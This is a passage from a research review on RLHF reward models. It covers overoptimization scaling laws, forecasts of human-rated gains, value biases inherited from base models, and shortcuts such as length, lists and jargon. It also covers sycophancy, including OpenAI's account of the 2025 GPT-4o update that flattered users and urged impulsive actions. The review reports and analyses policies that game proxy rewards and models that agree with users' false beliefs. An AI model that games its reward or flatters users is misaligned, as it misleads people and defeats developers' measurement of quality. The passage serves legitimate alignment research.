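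Larger proxy reward models, and those trained on more labels, gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from tuning because it started out better, but its quality peaked at nearly the same divergence $K$. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger $K$ than best-of-$n$ selection for the same effect, so $K$ can't be used to compare how hard different methods have optimized.

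The drift penalty did not improve the gold score at any given $K$ and acted like stopping the tuning earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Fresh labels may help more. If developers split the tuning into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each, the formula predicts an extra gain of $b\sqrt{K}\log k$. This assumes the constants stay the same in every round, which the team didn't test.

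### What later work confirms and adds

Dropping the separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao used for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO. It used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. The exact formula is less certain than the general shape, since a quadratic in $\sqrt{K}$ fitted about equally well.

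Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of possible responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a developer with $M$ comparisons can gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

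where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit has a simple source. The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average, and $M$ comparisons can reveal something about at most $2M$ responses. Up to that limit, more optimization helps. Beyond it, the data can't tell the policy where to go, so the allowed $K$ should grow only with the logarithm of the dataset.

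The test used a 70-billion-parameter NVIDIA reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 97% to 99% of its variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, however, $\log M$ fitted nearly as well (99.0% against 99.2%). The relationship with $\sqrt{\log M}$ still held, though slightly less closely, when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

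If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the peak by only 40%. Extra labels of the same kind therefore have steeply diminishing returns. The experiment didn't test whether more detailed labels would do better, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### Forecasting the gain from repeated ratings

All these curves describe what happened after optimization. An October 2026 method tries to forecast the start of the curve from human ratings collected beforehand. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, start with a few hundred texts that several people have rated and that a proxy has scored. They model gentle optimization as giving more weight to high-scoring texts, and prove that for small $K$ the gain in human ratings is approximately

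$$A\sqrt{K} + BK$$

This has the same form as Gao's best-of-$n$ curve, with $-B$ in place of $b$, but the constants come from the ratings instead of a fit to the outcome. Let $J$ be a text's average human rating minus the overall mean, and $z$ its proxy score in standard deviations from the mean. Then

$$A = \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}[Jz], \qquad B = \mathbb{E}[Jz^2] - \tfrac{2}{3}\,\mathbb{E}[Jz]\,\mathbb{E}[z^3]$$

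$A$ measures how strongly ratings rise with the proxy's score, and $B$ corrects for the shape of that relationship. A proxy that reliably detects terrible summaries but can't distinguish decent ones from excellent ones will usually have a positive $A$ and a negative $B$. If the correlation with human ratings is 0.5 and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, $A$ is 0.71. With $B = -0.3$ and $K = 0.1$, the forecast gain is $0.22 - 0.03 = 0.19$.

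Choi and colleagues estimated the constants on 30% of the texts in existing datasets and tested the forecasts on the rest. For the human proxies, they used one rater's scores as the proxy and the other raters' scores as the measure of quality. The table gives the results at $K = 0.1$, in each dataset's own units.

| Texts and proxy | Average actual gain | Error of the forecast | Error with $A$ only | Error from rater reliability only |
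|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, human rater | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| News summaries, GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.151 |
| Machine translations, human rater | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 | 0.623 |
| Stories, human rater | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.021 |

The forecast in the last column uses the consistency of the human ratings but ignores how well the proxy matches them. Consistent ratings make it possible to measure quality, but they don't show whether the proxy tracks it. For GPT-4o, this forecast was worse than predicting no gain.

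The forecasts cover only very gentle optimization. Even choosing the better of two answers usually gives $K = 0.19$, which is outside the range that Choi and colleagues checked. Only 4 of their 2,101 best-of-N cases fell inside it. The main tests reweighted existing texts without generating new ones. When they tuned a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO, the actual gain was 0.021, about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved. The forecast's average error was 0.017, barely lower than the error from predicting no gain. The method is therefore better suited to rejecting a poor proxy early than to deciding when to stop training.

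### Who decides what counts as better?

Only one group of these results measures quality with people's judgements:

| Result | Measure of quality |
|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, best-of-N and PPO | Standard tests, mostly with checkable answers |
| Razin and colleagues | ArmoRM |
| Shang and colleagues | ArmoRM, with another reward model and a GPT judge in further tests |
| Gao and colleagues | A 6-billion-parameter reward model |
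| Direct alignment curves | GPT-4 |
| Aouad and colleagues | A 70-billion-parameter reward model |
| Choi and colleagues, main forecasts | Human ratings of existing texts |
| Choi and colleagues, DPO test | Another reward model |

A reward model is a convenient judge because it can grade millions of answers and scores the same answer the same way every time. But it may share the proxy's weaknesses. If both overrate long answers, the gold score will keep rising after people stop seeing improvement, so quality as people judge it will peak before the gold score does. Gao and colleagues raise this possibility, and also note that their setup leaves out any difference between what annotators choose and what they want. *Patterning in Practice* reports that ArmoRM scores only 69.2% on RM-Bench and 55.8% on the hardest part, which is another reason to doubt it as a stand-in for people.

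These weaknesses cast more doubt on the exact numbers than on the general findings. The mathematics of training implies that a flat reward slows learning, whichever judge grades the answers, and quality rose and then fell with several judges. But the right number of answers to sample, or the right time to stop training, could easily differ when people do the judging.

Having people compare answers from a few stages of training is affordable. If annotators prefer the less optimized answers 55% of the time, about 780 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. At the $1.30 per pair that Banerjee and colleagues estimated, each check between two stages costs about $1,000. These studies would have needed to repeat it for dozens of reward models, which would have cost far more, but a developer releasing one policy needs only a few such checks.

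## Do reward models encode human values or something else?

People's judgements are only one source of a reward model's scores. The model starts as a language model pretrained on a huge amount of text (the base model), and training on preference pairs then adjusts it. A strange score can therefore come from the labels, the base model, or the training objective, which reinforces any feature that helps predict people's choices, even if people chose for other reasons. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one and keeping the others fixed, but they first have to find out which features raise the scores.

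### Scoring every one-token answer

Benchmarks test a reward model on a few thousand selected answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Their vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nine of them were in the top twenty on RewardBench.

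Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The Gemma-based model ranked "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top and gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first, also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly, and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code.

The team also had the models rank more than 7,000 things, people and concepts from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. The rankings from any two reward models had an average Kendall correlation of 0.55, so they put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time. The models' average correlation with the visitors' ranking was 0.29, which corresponds to agreement on about 65% of pairs. The site's 12,515 users aren't a representative sample and they also see pictures,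 so the second correlation is a poor measure of how far the models are from human values in general. The disagreement between reward models is harder to explain by such differences, because they all scored the same items for the same question.

Christian and colleagues also asked for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever. If the scores measured how good something is, the second ranking should roughly reverse the first, but it didn't. Many tokens scored badly for both questions, and a few scored well for both, including "depends" and "impossible". For the positive question, scores distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. On average, this pattern reversed for the negative question, but only five of the ten models showed this reversal.

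Christian and colleagues compare this to framing effects in people, who look for good features when choosing an option and bad ones when rejecting it. A simpler explanation may be that a reward model scores answers, not the things they name. A code fragment is a bad answer to either question, while a hedge is tolerable for both. Christian and colleagues also suggest that asking annotators only which response is better may leave reward models poor at telling bad responses from very bad ones, but they didn't test this by changing the annotators' question.

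Common words scored higher than rare ones in all ten models for "best", in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". Common words also tend to be more positive. After the researchers corrected for this, the effect appeared in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". It probably comes from the base model, which was originally trained to predict the next word.

The most worrying results concern groups of people. Visitors to the website ranked "Black people" around 203rd, while the reward models ranked the term about 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that training for harmlessness caused this. If such terms appear mostly in responses that annotators rejected as offensive, a reward model can learn to penalize the terms themselves. They didn't check the training data, but one of their results fits this explanation. When they searched for one reward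 model's lowest-scoring short answers to questions about the greatest and the worst thing ever, "Jews" appeared for both. If the model had learned that Jews are bad, the word should have scored well as an answer about the worst thing. Low scores for both look more like a penalty on mentioning the group at all. Such a penalty could still do harm, because a policy trained on these scores may avoid mentioning these groups even when a good answer would discuss them.

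One-word answers are very different from the full responses that reward models learn from, and the audit didn't measure how the scores affect a tuned policy. The audit is good evidence that reward models with similar benchmark results aren't interchangeable, but weaker evidence about how any of them would judge a normal answer.

### What the base model contributes

The ten reward models differed in size, developer and training data, so the audit couldn't show why some favoured "love" and others "freedom". Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, investigated this with a list of 263 words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "capability", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "friends" and "family", concern relationships. Across 27 positive questions, Llama-based reward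 models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Across 27 negative questions, the pattern reversed.

The difference is moderate. On average, the top ten tokens from Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3, so they also favoured communion, but less strongly.

The researchers then looked at the language models on which the reward models were built. Llama gave relatively high probabilities to agency words as answers to the positive questions, and Gemma did the same for communion words. Both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions showed this difference, so it existed before anyone trained a reward model.

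A second test used the idea behind direct alignment, where the log of a probability ratio serves as the reward. Christian and colleagues treated Gemma as the frozen copy and Llama as the tuned policy, and calculated what reward would have turned one into the other. The raw log ratio is largest for junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average probability:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

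Here $p$ is a token's probability under Gemma and $q$ is its probability under Llama. A token whose probability goes from 10% to 40% scores 0.35. A very unlikely token that goes from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million has a much larger log ratio but scores almost zero. Of about 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting marker. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma models (2 to 27 billion).

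The most direct evidence comes from the team's own reward models, trained from a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical preference data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With subsets of another dataset, the gap shrank as the number of pairs rose from 13,000 to 106,000. The researchers conclude that substantially reducing the gap takes about 100,000 pairs or more, which is more than twice as many as HelpSteer3 has.

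That number isn't a general threshold, because reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. The team also trained only a small set of added parameters, which may preserve more of the base model than full training would. Another pair of reward models still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 preferences, but their training method is designed to protect the base model's ability to write text. The two models that ranked "love" and "freedom" highest in the first audit belong to the same family as this pair, so that example is probably more extreme than usual.

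Reasonable people rank freedom and love differently, so a reward model isn't wrong to favor either one. But annotators didn't choose the model's ranking. Preference pairs seldom depend on whether freedom matters more than love, and training leaves much of the base model's ranking in place on questions the labels don't settle.

### What the labels cover

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) examines which human values appear in preference data. Five people sorted 6,501 texts from the Anthropic-HH preference dataset into seven categories of value, and they agreed closely on a test set (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85). Information seeking accounted for 37% of the texts, wisdom or knowledge for 31%, well-being and peace for 6%, and justice and rights for only 3%. The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on the whole dataset. In a check of 500 results, 84%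 were correct.

Obi and colleagues conclude that the dataset emphasizes useful information over social and civic values. This describes the topics of the conversations better than the annotators' preferences. A question about which branch of the military has the most personnel counts as "wisdom/knowledge", whichever answer the annotator picked. A reward model learns from the difference between chosen and rejected responses, and the values found in the two sets were almost the same. Wisdom or knowledge made up 33.8% of the chosen texts and 33.7% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights made up 1.8% of both. The method could hardly have found a difference, because the classifier read at most 128 tokens and, in a long conversation, may not have reached the response that the annotator judged.

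The audit is more useful as a measure of how much data the dataset has on each subject. If 1.8% of the dataset concerns justice and rights, a reward model is trained on about 3,000 comparisons on that subject. The results on agency and communion suggest that with so little data, the base model will strongly influence how the reward model scores responses on the subject.

### Length, lists and jargon

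A reward model can also learn the wrong reason for a choice. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features that may act as shortcuts: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature at a time while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models and three AI judges.

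The choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time on average. Some of that is noise, since a majority of three is unreliable on close pairs. For reward models, the conflict was worst for jargon and vagueness, at over 50%. Reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people mostly liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs. A preference for lists is therefore not always a fault in the reward model.

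The researchers looked for the origin of these habits in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response had a list, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. These leanings are mild, but training can magnify them, just as it magnifies a 60/40 split among annotators. If the list were the only thing the reward model could use to predict the choice, it would score the version with the list higher every time, even though annotators chose it only 65.5% of the time. Tuning a policy with $\beta = 0.1$ would then multiply its odds of writing the list rather than plain prose by about 600. The slighter leaning towards jargon would multiply the odds of jargon by about six.

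The training objective also doesn't distinguish what caused annotators' choices from what merely correlated with them. If longer answers and answers with lists were usually more complete, annotators may have chosen them for completeness, but a reward model that gives higher scores to length or lists predicts those choices almost as well.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by adding training pairs in which the version rewritten with more padding or jargon was always rejected. Conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the models performed about as well on RewardBench as before. Nobody judged the added pairs, because the researchers had decided in advance that the rewritten version was worse. The method therefore corrects a shortcut only if developers already know about it and are right that it is a fault.

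### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, appears to come partly from the preference labels. Sharma and colleagues analyzed Anthropic-HH and found that annotators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports that this held after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Annotators may find agreement more supportive, or they may share the user's misconception.

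Shapira and colleagues work out what tuning does with such a leaning. The formula for how tuning changes the odds between two answers carries over to two groups of answers, those that agree with a false belief and those that correct it:

$$\frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{tuned}}(\text{correct})} = \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct})} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agree}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{correct}\big]}$$

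Suppose the frozen copy agrees 20% of the time and agreeing earns 0.2 more reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise by a factor of $e^2$, or 7.4, and the tuned policy agrees 65% of the time. If the copy agreed only 1% of the time, the tuned policy would agree 7% of the time. A biased reward therefore does much less harm to a policy that is confident of the facts. Because the reward is exponentiated, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can also outweigh many ordinary ones.

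To measure how often reward models favor agreement with the user, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of samples made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others, as the theory predicts.

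Annotators did not necessarily prefer the falsehood on 30% to 40% of prompts. The theory attributes the preference for falsehoods to annotators by assuming unlimited data and a reward model that can fit any preference. A real reward model may be unable to distinguish the right answer from a wrong one, and then a confident or friendly tone can decide the score. Some of the preference for falsehoods could therefore come from gaps in the base model's knowledge.

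Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a user who is wrong. In the example above, a penalty of 0.2 would bring agreement back to 20%. But agreement is hard to detect, because a user can imply a belief without stating it, and a policy may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when people judge answers to their own prompts, because they will favour answers that match their own mistakes. They haven't tested this, but chatbot feedback buttons collect this kind of judgement.

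### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. One of several changes in the update was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the clicks probably increased sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

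The checks before release mostly missed the model's sycophancy. Standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small share of users also went well, but it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as the training, so it had the same weakness. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

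OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that removes the clicks and keeps the other changes, so it's uncertain how much the clicks contributed. The account is still important evidence because it describes a failure in a product that 500 million people used each week. The failure also differs from the shortcuts above, in which a reward model fails to learn what its labels measure, for example by scoring an answer as complete because it contains a list. Here, some users apparently did like the flattering answers when they clicked, so a reward model that predicted their clicks perfectly would have had the same problem.

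The tendency extends beyond one update. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites 2025 research in which models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user presented.

### Can a reward model follow values that a user states?

One remedy for a single reward model with leanings of its own is to state the user's values in the input. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They built 288 artificial users by combining 18 sets of values, drawn from real World Values Survey answers, with 16 sets of style preferences, such as concise or verbose and warm or cold. For each of 24 questions, GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers that differed in values, style or both. Six models then had to pick the answer that suited the user. Four were general language models acting as judges, and two were trained reward models from the Skywork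 series.

The best model was right just under 75% of the time when given the user's full profile, up from 42% with no information about the user. Accuracy was above 99% when only the facts relevant to the question were given. The 99% figure is high by design, because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly under those conditions. The drop to 75% is still informative, because a full profile had about 200 statements of value and the models often failed to work out which of them applied. Something similar happened when researchers gave reward models raw personal details or past questions.

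Without a profile, the models favoured secular answers, such as ones that gave little importance to God or national pride. They also tended to favour a cold, formal style and difficult wording, and most favoured longer answers. The values they favoured are closest to those of 29% of the survey's respondents. The largest group, at 41%, holds traditional values and puts economic and physical security first. The source of the secular leaning is unclear because the test didn't vary the base model or the labels, and GPT-4o may have written more persuasive answers for the secular side.

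When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the models chose the style match more often, by 33 percentage points on average. Profiles contain far more statements about values than about style, which could have made the relevant value harder to pick out, but the models still favored style when Ghate and colleagues used four statements of each kind. A user who opposes abortion and likes short answers would therefore often get a short answer supporting abortion rights. Most people would probably consider that worse than a long answer that matches their values, though the researchers didn't ask people about this.

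### Does a choice between two answers reveal a value?

These results bear on the older question of whether preferences are evidence of values. A person's values are the standards, such as honesty or fairness, by which they would judge their own choices. A preference is only a leaning towards one option, and it may come from habit, mood or a pleasant tone.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues against relying on choices between two answers, because the things an annotator cares about depend on each other in ways that such a choice can't express. The choices still convey simple features that tend to accompany quality, such as agreement with the user. On this view, sycophancy is a structural result of training on preferences, and no amount of preference data will remove it.

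A single choice between two responses doesn't reveal which value led to it, but well-chosen pairs of responses can. Suppose one annotator cares about truth and another likes agreement. When the user is right, both pick the same response, so even a million such pairs couldn't distinguish the annotators. When the user is wrong, they pick different responses, and a few hundred pairs would be enough. Shapira and colleagues also found that, on most prompts, correcting the user earned a higher average reward than agreeing, which would be surprising if reward models learned only to favor agreement.

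The GPT-4o case raises a more difficult objection. If people choose flattery in the moment and regret it later, better comparison pairs will only record the momentary choice more accurately. A developer then has to decide whether to trust the initial choice or the later regret, and can't decide that from data on initial choices.

Defenders of preference data can reply that other evidence of human values has similar problems. When people state their values in a survey, they may describe who they would like to be, and general principles don't settle what to do when honesty and kindness conflict. A choice at least concerns two actual answers. Some evidence also suggests that reward models learn more than surface features from choices. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) breaks a reward model's internal activity into separate features and has GPT-4o describe the texts that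 activate each one. One feature that rises with human preference responds to privacy, respect and responsible communication, and another to structured calculation and programming. This shows that the model detects ethical subjects and that this signal correlates with people's choices, but not that the model weighs those subjects as people would.

The harder a policy optimizes against the evidence, the better that evidence also has to be. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that maximizes an imperfect reward will cause a catastrophe unless that reward contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. A set of 100,000 choices between two answers can supply at most 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes. The paper also proves that even a little information can improve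 outcomes if developers limit the optimization enough.

The first proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about outcomes outside its known group. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work. A reward model built on a language model can generalize much further, because training on text has already taught the base model a lot about how people discuss honesty, harm and fairness. A reward model built without the base model's leanings would also lack that knowledge, and developers would need far more than 100,000 choices to replace it.
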